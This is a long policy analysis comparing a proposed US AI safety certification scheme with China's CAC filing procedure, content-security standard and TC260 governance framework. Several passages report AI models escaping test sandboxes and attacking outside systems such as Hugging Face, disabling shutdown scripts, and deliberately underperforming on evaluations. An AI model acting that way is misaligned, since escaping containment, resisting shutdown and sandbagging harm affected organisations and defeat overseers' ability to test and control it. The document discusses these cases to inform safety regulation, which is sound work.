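# Would China match a US system of AI safety certification, rely on it, or do neither?

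## The question and the state of US testing before release

Under AI safety certification, a proposed form of regulation, an authorised body would test an advanced AI model for specified dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer could release the model only if it passed. The United States has no such requirement as of early December 2026. American developers choose whether to submit models to the government for testing, and six large companies have promised the White House that they will police themselves. China already requires a review before release, but that review largely concerns content. If the United States made a safety test compulsory, China could create an equivalent requirement, accept American certificates, agree with the United States to recognise each other's certificates, or keep its own different rules.

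The choice matters to both countries because a dangerous model can hurt people who never bought it and live far from its developer. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models under test had got into outside organisations' systems, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Because such attacks travel over the internet, an American rule that binds only American developers leaves Americans exposed to models developed elsewhere, and a Chinese rule that binds only Chinese developers leaves people in China similarly exposed.

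A country that tests alone also fears losing ground. President Trump told reporters in late July that he did not want restrictions that would make the United States "come in second to China". If a test delayed each American release by a month and Chinese developers skipped it, American companies would lose customers during that month and, in the government's view, the United States would lose part of its lead. A similarly burdensome Chinese requirement would remove most of that objection, so whether American officials would adopt a certificate depends partly on what they expect China to do.

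### Terms, and four possible responses

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Some frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters (the weights) on its own servers and sells access. Others are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the weights. This difference matters a great deal for testing before release, because a developer who finds a fault in a closed model can patch or withdraw it, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight one.

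*Pre-deployment testing* means examining a model for specified dangers before users get it. Most of it consists of *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether the model could help someone do serious harm or could escape human control. A developer can run these tests itself and publish the scores. A *certificate*, which is more demanding, is a formal statement by an authorised body that a particular version of a model met a stated standard. *Accreditation* is formal confirmation that a testing or certifying body is competent to do its work.

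China's possible responses to an American certificate come down to four:

- *Matching.* China requires its own tests for the same dangers before release, and its regulator can withhold approval. The Chinese start-up Moonshot, for example, could not post the weights of its next Kimi model until a Chinese laboratory had checked how well the model breaks into computer networks.
- *Reliance.* China's regulator accepts an American certificate, or the test results behind it, without repeating the work. A hospital in Shanghai might get permission to use an American model on the strength of the American paperwork.
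- *Mutual recognition.* The two governments agree that each will accept the other's results or certificates, so that Alibaba could offer its Qwen models to American companies with a Chinese certificate and OpenAI could enter China with an American one.
- *Neither.* China keeps its own different rules. It might go on checking a chatbot's answers for prohibited material and leave the chatbot's hacking skills to the developer's conscience.

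An importing country can rely on a foreign certificate fully, by accepting it as it is, or partly, by running a shortened check on it, called *validation*. Mutual recognition would be close to matching, because China would need its own certificate to offer in exchange.

Chinese companies could seek American certification without China relying on it. If American law kept uncertified models off American websites, Moonshot might well pay an American auditor to test Kimi to keep its American users, without the Chinese government doing anything. China would rely on the US system only if a Chinese regulator treated the American certificate as a reason to allow a model in China.

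### The certification proposal of July 2026

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (Tech Policy Press, 14 July 2026), Mark MacCarthy suggests that China might "piggy-back" on American testing. MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University who teaches technology policy, begins with the possibility that each country will shut out the other's models. Chinese authorities have approved no American model for use in China. They long tolerated access through overseas proxies, he writes, but recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow American surveillance. In Washington, two House committees are investigating the risks of Chinese models, and the Defense Department and other agencies already keep them out of government systems.

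MacCarthy argues that full bans would be costly because American companies have built on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb reportedly uses Qwen in customer service. The analyst Paul Kedrosky puts Chinese open models at more than a third of enterprise use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to a range of models. Companies that use OpenRouter are shopping around for models, so the figure probably overstates dependence in the wider economy. MacCarthy concludes that neither government will leave its market open without some guarantee of security, and that certification could supply one.

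Under the system, a neutral technical standards body would write standards for reducing risk in three areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test each model against the standards, and a model that met them would get a certificate. The requirement would apply to every model, including open-weight Chinese ones, and MacCarthy calls this coverage crucial.

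It is also the hardest to enforce, since an American agency has little power over a developer in China that posts its weights online and has no American office. MacCarthy would instead require distributors (cloud providers, Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub) to make sure that a foreign open-weight model had passed the American certification before they hosted it. He names no enforcement mechanism for closed American models.

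He discusses China's role only briefly. He says Beijing might adopt a similar regime or rely on the American one, and he thinks China's existing content review would be easy to adapt. As a first step, he suggests only that the two governments use their planned dialogue to share information about risks and test methods, without expecting an agreement.

MacCarthy does not identify the standards body. He calls it neutral, but hosts would check for American certificates, so he may mean only that it would be neutral between companies. A Chinese regulator would care a good deal whether it was also neutral between countries. Enforcement through hosts could keep an uncertified model off American websites, but users could still download the weights from a host abroad, and people would keep the copies they downloaded before the rule took effect. The rule would most constrain large companies that rent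 computing from cloud providers and employ lawyers, and least constrain people who want a model because it is dangerous.

There is a bigger gap between the fears MacCarthy lists and the dangers he would test for. Chinese officials warned users against Anthropic's models because they feared surveillance. American officials worry that entities in China will obtain advanced American models and use them to attack infrastructure. A certificate for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risk would not address the fear of surveillance, and it would only partly address the American worry, which is about who has access to the models. Both governments could still ban a model with a sound certificate for the reasons they give today.

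### The executive order of June 2026

The existing US arrangements date from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models cross it.

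The other job was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

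The 30 days in Trump's order run up to the day when the developer plans to give the model to the other trusted partners, and the public may get it later still. Press accounts, including The Standard's, somewhat inaccurately describe the period as a wait before public release. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model.

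Very little of this resembles certification. The benchmark covers cyber capability but not biology or loss of control, and it gives no pass or fail result. When a model crosses the threshold, the government asks for access, but the order leaves the developer free to release the model immediately, even if testing raises serious concerns. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell what falling below it means.

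The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, listed further weaknesses in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The service also noted that earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for telling the public about the tests. The June order extends this private, voluntary access and gives the intelligence agencies a more central role in it.

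The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected to that move. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it argued that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, as third-party assessors. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for who may become a trusted partner, since no public criteria exist.

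This would be an improvement within the United States. It would help a foreign regulator less, because the regulator still could not read the classified benchmark and the proposed assessors work under contract to the American defence department.

The order gives the government no power to block a model, but in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to a Reuters report that CNA published as *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. MacCarthy describes a "kill switch" that works through export-control directives, and he calls the overall result licensing in all but name. Officials therefore have a way to test models and a way to stop them, but no published rule that connects the two. Certification would provide that rule, so developers would know in advance which test results lead to a refusal.

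### An unpublished framework for closed models

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials discussed the framework privately with technology companies on 4 August. On 10 September 2026, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released it.

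Outsiders know its scope largely from accounts of the August meeting. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials had said to the companies that open-weight models, including those of their Chinese rivals, would fall outside the testing. The Straits Times carried that story as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption, as did Axios. Their agreement makes the reports somewhat more credible, but they concern a single meeting, and nobody outside it can check them against the text.

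If they are right, the administration decided against this feature three weeks after MacCarthy called it crucial in print. A voluntary programme could hardly have bound Chinese developers of open-weight models such as Moonshot and DeepSeek anyway. AFP's reporters thought the exemption was probably meant to help the United States stay competitive with China, and American companies such as Meta and Nvidia develop open models too. But it has the odd result that a closed American model now faces a government review, though an optional one, while an open Chinese model of similar strength does not. The comparison is realistic, since Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shook investors' confidence that the American lead would last. Opponents of unilateral US testing usually warn that China will refuse to test, but here Washington exempted open Chinese models before China had to decide whether to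 take part.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, complained that the country "still lacks a statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models. He said a closed-only framework concentrates the uncertainty on a handful of companies. A coalition from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, which is still secret. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers largely missed the preview. Secrecy is a more basic problem for a foreign government, which can't copy or accept a standard it hasn't seen.

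Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the loose structure at a conference in August. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of getting through the process. That is a fair objection to a statute that lists particular tests, but a weaker one to MacCarthy's design, in which the law need only require a model to pass tests that a technical body can rewrite. Frequent model updates would still cause trouble under that design, because a certificate covers only one version of a model. A developer that revises its model every few weeks would have to either wait for new certificates or sell a version that the old one doesn't cover.

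Not everyone in the administration shares Cairncross's view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers. Under his plan, companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. This is the closest any idea from inside the government has come to a certifying body, though Bloomberg could not establish whether it was part of the June order or separate from it.

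### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent the models from hacking or getting into technical systems by accident. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them when they do not. The third is an independent external auditor that assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

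All four layers concern how the company monitors its models. An auditor could find that monitoring excellent and still have no opinion on whether a particular model can help design a pathogen. A certificate concerns the model itself, and a report on the company's management would be little help to a foreign regulator who has to decide about one product.

The Accord is voluntary. On legislation, its signatories said only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. It did set some dates when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are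 due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date.

The auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards do, so for the first weeks at least, each auditor may have to work out with its client what counts as good enough. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing internal safeguards, as the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco reported in *EUA* (2026).

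The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, so his report is due around the start of February 2027. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), his panel will look at how the government learns of breaches and hacks and at ways to strengthen its response under existing authorities. The reference to existing authorities does not suggest a new power to refuse a release, though Clayton could still recommend one. LBC also reported that Trump said, a few days before he announced the force, that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. This matters most for mutual recognition, the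 only one of the four responses that needs US agreement as well as a Chinese decision.

### The government's testing centre

Somebody in government would have to run or supervise the tests. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) describes a centre in some difficulty, with $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking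 why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

CAISI's formal role has shrunk as well. In the June order, Trump put the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as covered and gave the director of NIST a consulting role. The order does not name the centre.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that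 being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is an understandable hope given its budget.

The reported arrangement is debatable for a purely domestic programme, but it looks worse once a foreign regulator is involved. In July, according to Bloomberg, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of acquiring banned Nvidia chips and of improper distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of American ones. If Moonshot applied for an American certificate under this arrangement, the testers handling its application would answer to the official who made those accusations. Even if his accusations are correct, Chinese officials would have an easy reason to distrust the result.

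The shortage is technical as well as institutional. Many current systems are agents, which carry out long sequences of steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they act. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether a flight was booked correctly. An agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, and a tester will find it only by reading every step. A standards body would have to decide how to score those steps before any auditor could certify an agent.

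### State laws and bills in Congress

Several state AI safety laws, as Crowell & Moring summarise them, require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits. In October 2026, California's governor signed laws that set up a process for vetting AI auditors, which is the closest American law has come to accreditation. On this description, no state requires a model to pass a test before release. MacCarthy presents pre-deployment review as the general approach of several state laws and of a draft House bill, the "Great American AI Act", which somewhat overstates what they require, judging by other accounts of these texts.

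The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in July. The Congressional Research Service describes it as outlining frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. On 23 July, part of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would give developers duties that vary with their size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the independent audits in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

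The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's deployment or internal use, if the Secretary finds that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

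Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft, which would give the government a narrower power. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. To qualify, the risk would have to be foreseeable, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and stem from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

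Both bills let the developer go ahead unless an official or a judge finds a grave and imminent danger, and they put the burden of finding it on the government. A certificate would instead make the developer wait until the model has passed. China's filing system already makes the developer wait, since a public generative AI service must register before launch. In that one respect, whatever the merits of what it checks, China's system is closer to a certificate than the leading American bills are.

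The bills do cover some dangers that arise before release, which a release certificate would miss. OpenAI's software had escaped from a test when it attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's three incidents also happened during testing. A rule that applies at release would have come too late in these cases, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency power extends to development and internal use.

Other proposals come closer to making testing a condition of release. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a House seat in November, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. Senator Bernie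 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 while Trump remains in the White House. Crowell & Moring see bipartisan interest in several of these ideas but consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Given how Trump has described regulation so far, a law requiring AI models to pass tests before release looks less likely in the next two years than one requiring audits.

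### What a certificate would still need

Before a regulator in Beijing had anything to match or accept, the United States would need at least:

- a public standard with a pass mark, covering biological and loss-of-control risk as well as cyber;
- a law that makes release depend on passing and names the body that may refuse;
- federal accreditation for testers, who would have to be independent both of the developers and of the officials charged with keeping America ahead;
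- coverage of open-weight and foreign models, with hosts or someone else under a duty to check;
- a published document for each model version, and a rule for when an update makes it void.

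## What China already requires before a model is released

China already has two of the things on that list: a published standard with numerical pass marks, and a procedure that a developer must complete before opening a chatbot to the public. But the standard mostly covers what the chatbot says, and the procedure applies only to public services, so a model that nobody offers as a service can be released without completing it. Chinese officials have also written at length about the dangers that an American certificate would cover, including models that deceive their testers, but nearly all of that writing is advice.

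### The filing procedure

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other central government bodies on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They took effect on 15 August that year.

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the article as excluding research and internal applications. A start-up that plans to offer a chatbot can therefore train the model and let its own engineers use it indefinitely without telling the CAC under these rules.

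A provider has to deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) once it opens a chatbot to the public. It must carry out a security assessment if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise society, a condition quoted in Jia's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy paper for a Tsinghua University research centre. The wording is vague, but it would be hard to argue that it excludes a chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, also requires such a provider to file with the CAC.

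The start-up then runs the required tests, or pays a testing firm to run them, and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. If the provincial officials are satisfied, they pass the file to the CAC in Beijing, which issues a filing number. The Measures take the filing procedure from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give regulators 30 working days to register a complete file. The 30 days start only when the file is complete, so a start-up may wait much longer if officials return its file twice with questions.

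The CAC reports that 302 services had completed the procedure by the end of 2024. It publishes the names of services that succeed but not of those that fail. A start-up whose filing does not meet the requirements can fix the model and apply again. If it launches the chatbot anyway, regulators can order it to correct the breach and, in serious cases, to suspend the service.

### Is the filing really a licence?

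Chinese law distinguishes a filing (*bei'an*) from a licence (*xuke*). A company that files tells the state what it is doing, whereas one that needs a licence must wait for the state's approval. The Interim Measures use the language of filing, but a common claim is that the filing requirement has become a licence in practice.

The timing of the filings supports the claim. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a provider files within ten working days after its service starts, as one would expect with a register, but the provider of a generative AI service has to file before launch.

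The test supports it too. It appears in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that has applied since 1 November 2025. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, produced it. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration. Each check in the test ends in a verdict of compliant or non-compliant, which would not be needed for a register that only recorded who offers what.

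This standard, GB/T 45654—2025, is formally voluntary, since the "T" marks a recommended national standard. Jia wrote that its predecessor, a TC260 technical document from February 2024, also had no mandatory force, and that its effect would depend on how regulators, developers and third-party assessors used it. If officials accept only filings that meet a recommended standard, developers must meet it to launch.

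This evidence shows how the procedure is designed. Without a record of refusals, an outsider can't tell whether the CAC rejects half of the applicants or one in fifty. There is some reason to doubt that it applies every requirement strictly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and revise their models so quickly. So the claim looks right that companies have to wait for the CAC, but how hard it is to pass is much less certain.

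### The content-security test

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter for sensitive services such as medical information.

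To test for these risks, the provider builds banks of questions and draws samples from them. It also samples the model's training data. The main numbers are as follows.

| What the assessor checks | Drawn from | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
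| Refusal of questions it should refuse | At least 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Refusal of questions it should answer | At least 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, by hand | Each type of data, such as text or images | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | Each type of data | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |

The bank of 2,000 questions emphasises politics and discrimination. Each of the 17 risks in those two groups needs at least 50 questions, for a minimum of 850, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20, for a minimum of 280. The provider decides how to distribute the remaining 870. The provider must update the bank at least once a month, and a separate library of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords at least once a week.

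A chatbot can't pass by declining to talk about politics. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and a chatbot that refuses more than one in twenty of them fails. Passing is considerably harder than adding a blocklist, because the model has to discuss sensitive subjects acceptably.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks combined. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 about subversion, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and a model that got every one wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points. A Chinese official would be unlikely to approve such a model, but for the same reason nobody could test for biological weapons risks by adding questions to this bank. A model that answered every question about making a pathogen more infectious could still score well above 90%, even though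 a single good answer may be too many.

A larger difference is that a content-security test examines what a model says, while a dangerous-capability evaluation examines what it can do. The two overlap a little. An answer explaining how to build a bomb would presumably count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, and the model should refuse the question. But the 31 risks don't include the ability to break into a computer network, and no part of the test puts the model in a simulated network to see what it does. The standard does require developers to audit their code and check the model for backdoors, but those checks mainly protect the model from attackers. Certification would focus more on preventing the model from harming people.

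CSET made a related distinction when it introduced TC260's February 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It separated risks that are widely recognised abroad, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, from those specific to China's censored internet, such as how to answer questions about Chinese history. Translation can hide the difference, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who reads that China has safety requirements for generative AI may imagine something much closer to MacCarthy's proposal than these requirements are.

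After an important update, the provider repeats the safety assessment in-house and keeps a record for officials to inspect. This avoids the delay of certifying each version, but it leaves the provider to judge the safety of its own model.

### What Framework 3.0 adds

The dangers missing from the test appear in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee published it on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. It wrote all three under the CAC's direction or in support of its policies, with help from research institutes and companies on the latest, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

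In the preface, TC260 says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control its speed and direction. The list of risks includes models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that detected they were being tested and deliberately did worse to get a more favourable result. In the most serious cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and got into real systems outside. TC260 names no company, but these last cases closely resemble OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

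These are much the same dangers that American and British evaluators worry about, so Chinese officials are thinking about more than censorship. The framework also covers cyberattacks that AI agents carry out on their own initiative, and one of its principles is that AI must always remain under human control. It is broader than the usual American list because TC260 also treats foreign export controls, which can cut off supplies of chips and software, as one of AI's inherent safety risks.

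The framework is not currently mandatory, so a developer that skips one of its recommended tests breaks no law merely by doing so. In a television interview published as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter described the framework as guidance, and Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, agreed that it is not mandatory. He called it a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies, and suggested that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers. The TC260 document of February 2024 began with a similar status and became a national standard the following year, so guidance of this kind can become a formal standard fairly quickly.

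For the same reason, the framework cannot by itself give an outside evaluator a right to examine a model. If a developer refused access, the evaluator could not use the framework to demand it in court. TC260 does criticise closed models because their developers design the safety mechanisms alone, under opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), China has also not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has advocated. China relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

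Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the institutes that helped write the framework, has described how that testing might work. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. This resembles certification, and a Chinese safety certificate could probably grow out of it. But in the same report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. That assessment, from the regulator's own technical centre, suggests that third-party checks may not yet be routine.

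The framework also grades risks. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary, describes five grades, with detailed rules to follow for each industry. TC260 bases the grade on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The secret American threshold depends on cyber capability alone, so a very capable model with few users might rank higher in Washington than in Beijing.

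### Guides and standards for AI agents

Chinese regulators have moved faster on agents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued opinions on how companies should develop and use them. The regulators identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They also said users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say.

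Accounts differ on how binding the May opinions are. A Reuters story in The Standard describes them as rules that impose requirements on developers. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls them a policy document that signals where regulators are heading. The lawyers' description seems more accurate, since they trace a company's liability to existing duties in areas such as network security, personal data and contracts. A company whose agent leaks customer records already faces liability under those laws, even without the May opinions.

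Other guidance is more detailed than the opinions. In January TC260 circulated a draft of *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) for comment. It sets out general principles for using AI applications securely, and state banks, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud helped to write it. An appendix to Framework 3.0 covers an agent's whole life cycle. As OhmyNews summarises it, the operator gives each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, has a person approve any high-risk operation, and revokes the agent's credentials when it retires. This is sensible advice for a bank that deploys an agent, but it does little to help a regulator judge whether the underlying model was safe to release.

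China has begun drafting a *mandatory* national standard for agent safety, which is the project most likely to change the legal position. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. A mandatory standard would apply whether or not regulators chose to use it as a benchmark. How close it brings China to a US certification system will depend on whether it requires models to be tested before release or only regulates the companies that deploy agents. The standard is still being drafted, so that is not yet settled.

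### CnAISDA, Concordia AI and voluntary disclosure

China has no single state institute that tests frontier models as the American centre does. Foreigners often treat CnAISDA as the American centre's counterpart. It is usually called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name describes it more modestly as a research network. Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reports that CnAISDA hosted a safety session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, attended by the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson.

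At that session, a state research academy, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others released safety commitments for companies to sign. The commitments extended a December 2024 industry pledge and added promises to guard against frontier risks and cooperate internationally. The academy, which belongs to the network, said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify what they do.

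CnAISDA brings experts together and represents Chinese safety research to foreigners. Its members can encourage companies to test, but it does not decide filings, and companies do not need its approval to release a model. It may also lose its representative role. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation promoted by China would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Framework 3.0 is mildly consistent with that prediction, since TC260 singles out the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform in the framework's principle on international cooperation.

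In July 2026, Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, presented its latest monitoring of 47 frontier models from around the world, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). It warned that frontier models can find software vulnerabilities by themselves and might launch attacks, and that AI has begun to improve itself recursively. Agents are bringing these abilities into the software of banks, hospitals and factories. Development cycles have shortened from years to days, which leaves people much less time to review each model.

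This is closer to what an American certificate would cover than anything in the CAC's question bank. But Concordia is a private group and cannot make developers hand over their models or publish their own results. The national standard requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations and summarize the models and algorithms behind it, but not to disclose safety test scores. A Chinese developer can therefore complete a filing without the public learning how its model did, even on the content test.

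### Comparison with a matching regime

China comes closest to a matching regime in its power to refuse a release. The CAC can keep a public chatbot off the market until its filing is in order, which no American agency can do under the June order. China also meets the timing requirement if "release" means the launch of a public service.

China's required testing falls well short in the dangers it covers. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was already public, got past a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by Reuters. Moonshot and the CAC could not have learned about that behaviour from the content test, even if the model had scored perfectly on all 31 risks, because the test does not check for it. Chinese researchers evaluate models for cyber offence, deception and self-replication, but no binding rule requires developers to do so before release.

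The testing is only partly independent. A provider may assess its own model, and the companies that helped draft the standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which all have their own models to launch. The CAC, which is independent of these companies, then reviews the result. But it also enforces China's rules on speech, so an American regulator who received one of its approvals could not easily separate the CAC's judgment about danger from its judgment about politics.

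The biggest gap in China's requirements is in what they cover. Han Kun reads the Interim Measures as excluding internal use, which would let a Chinese company run a dangerous model on its own network for months without filing. The Measures also have no special rule for open-weight models, so one needs a filing only if somebody offers it to the Chinese public as a service.

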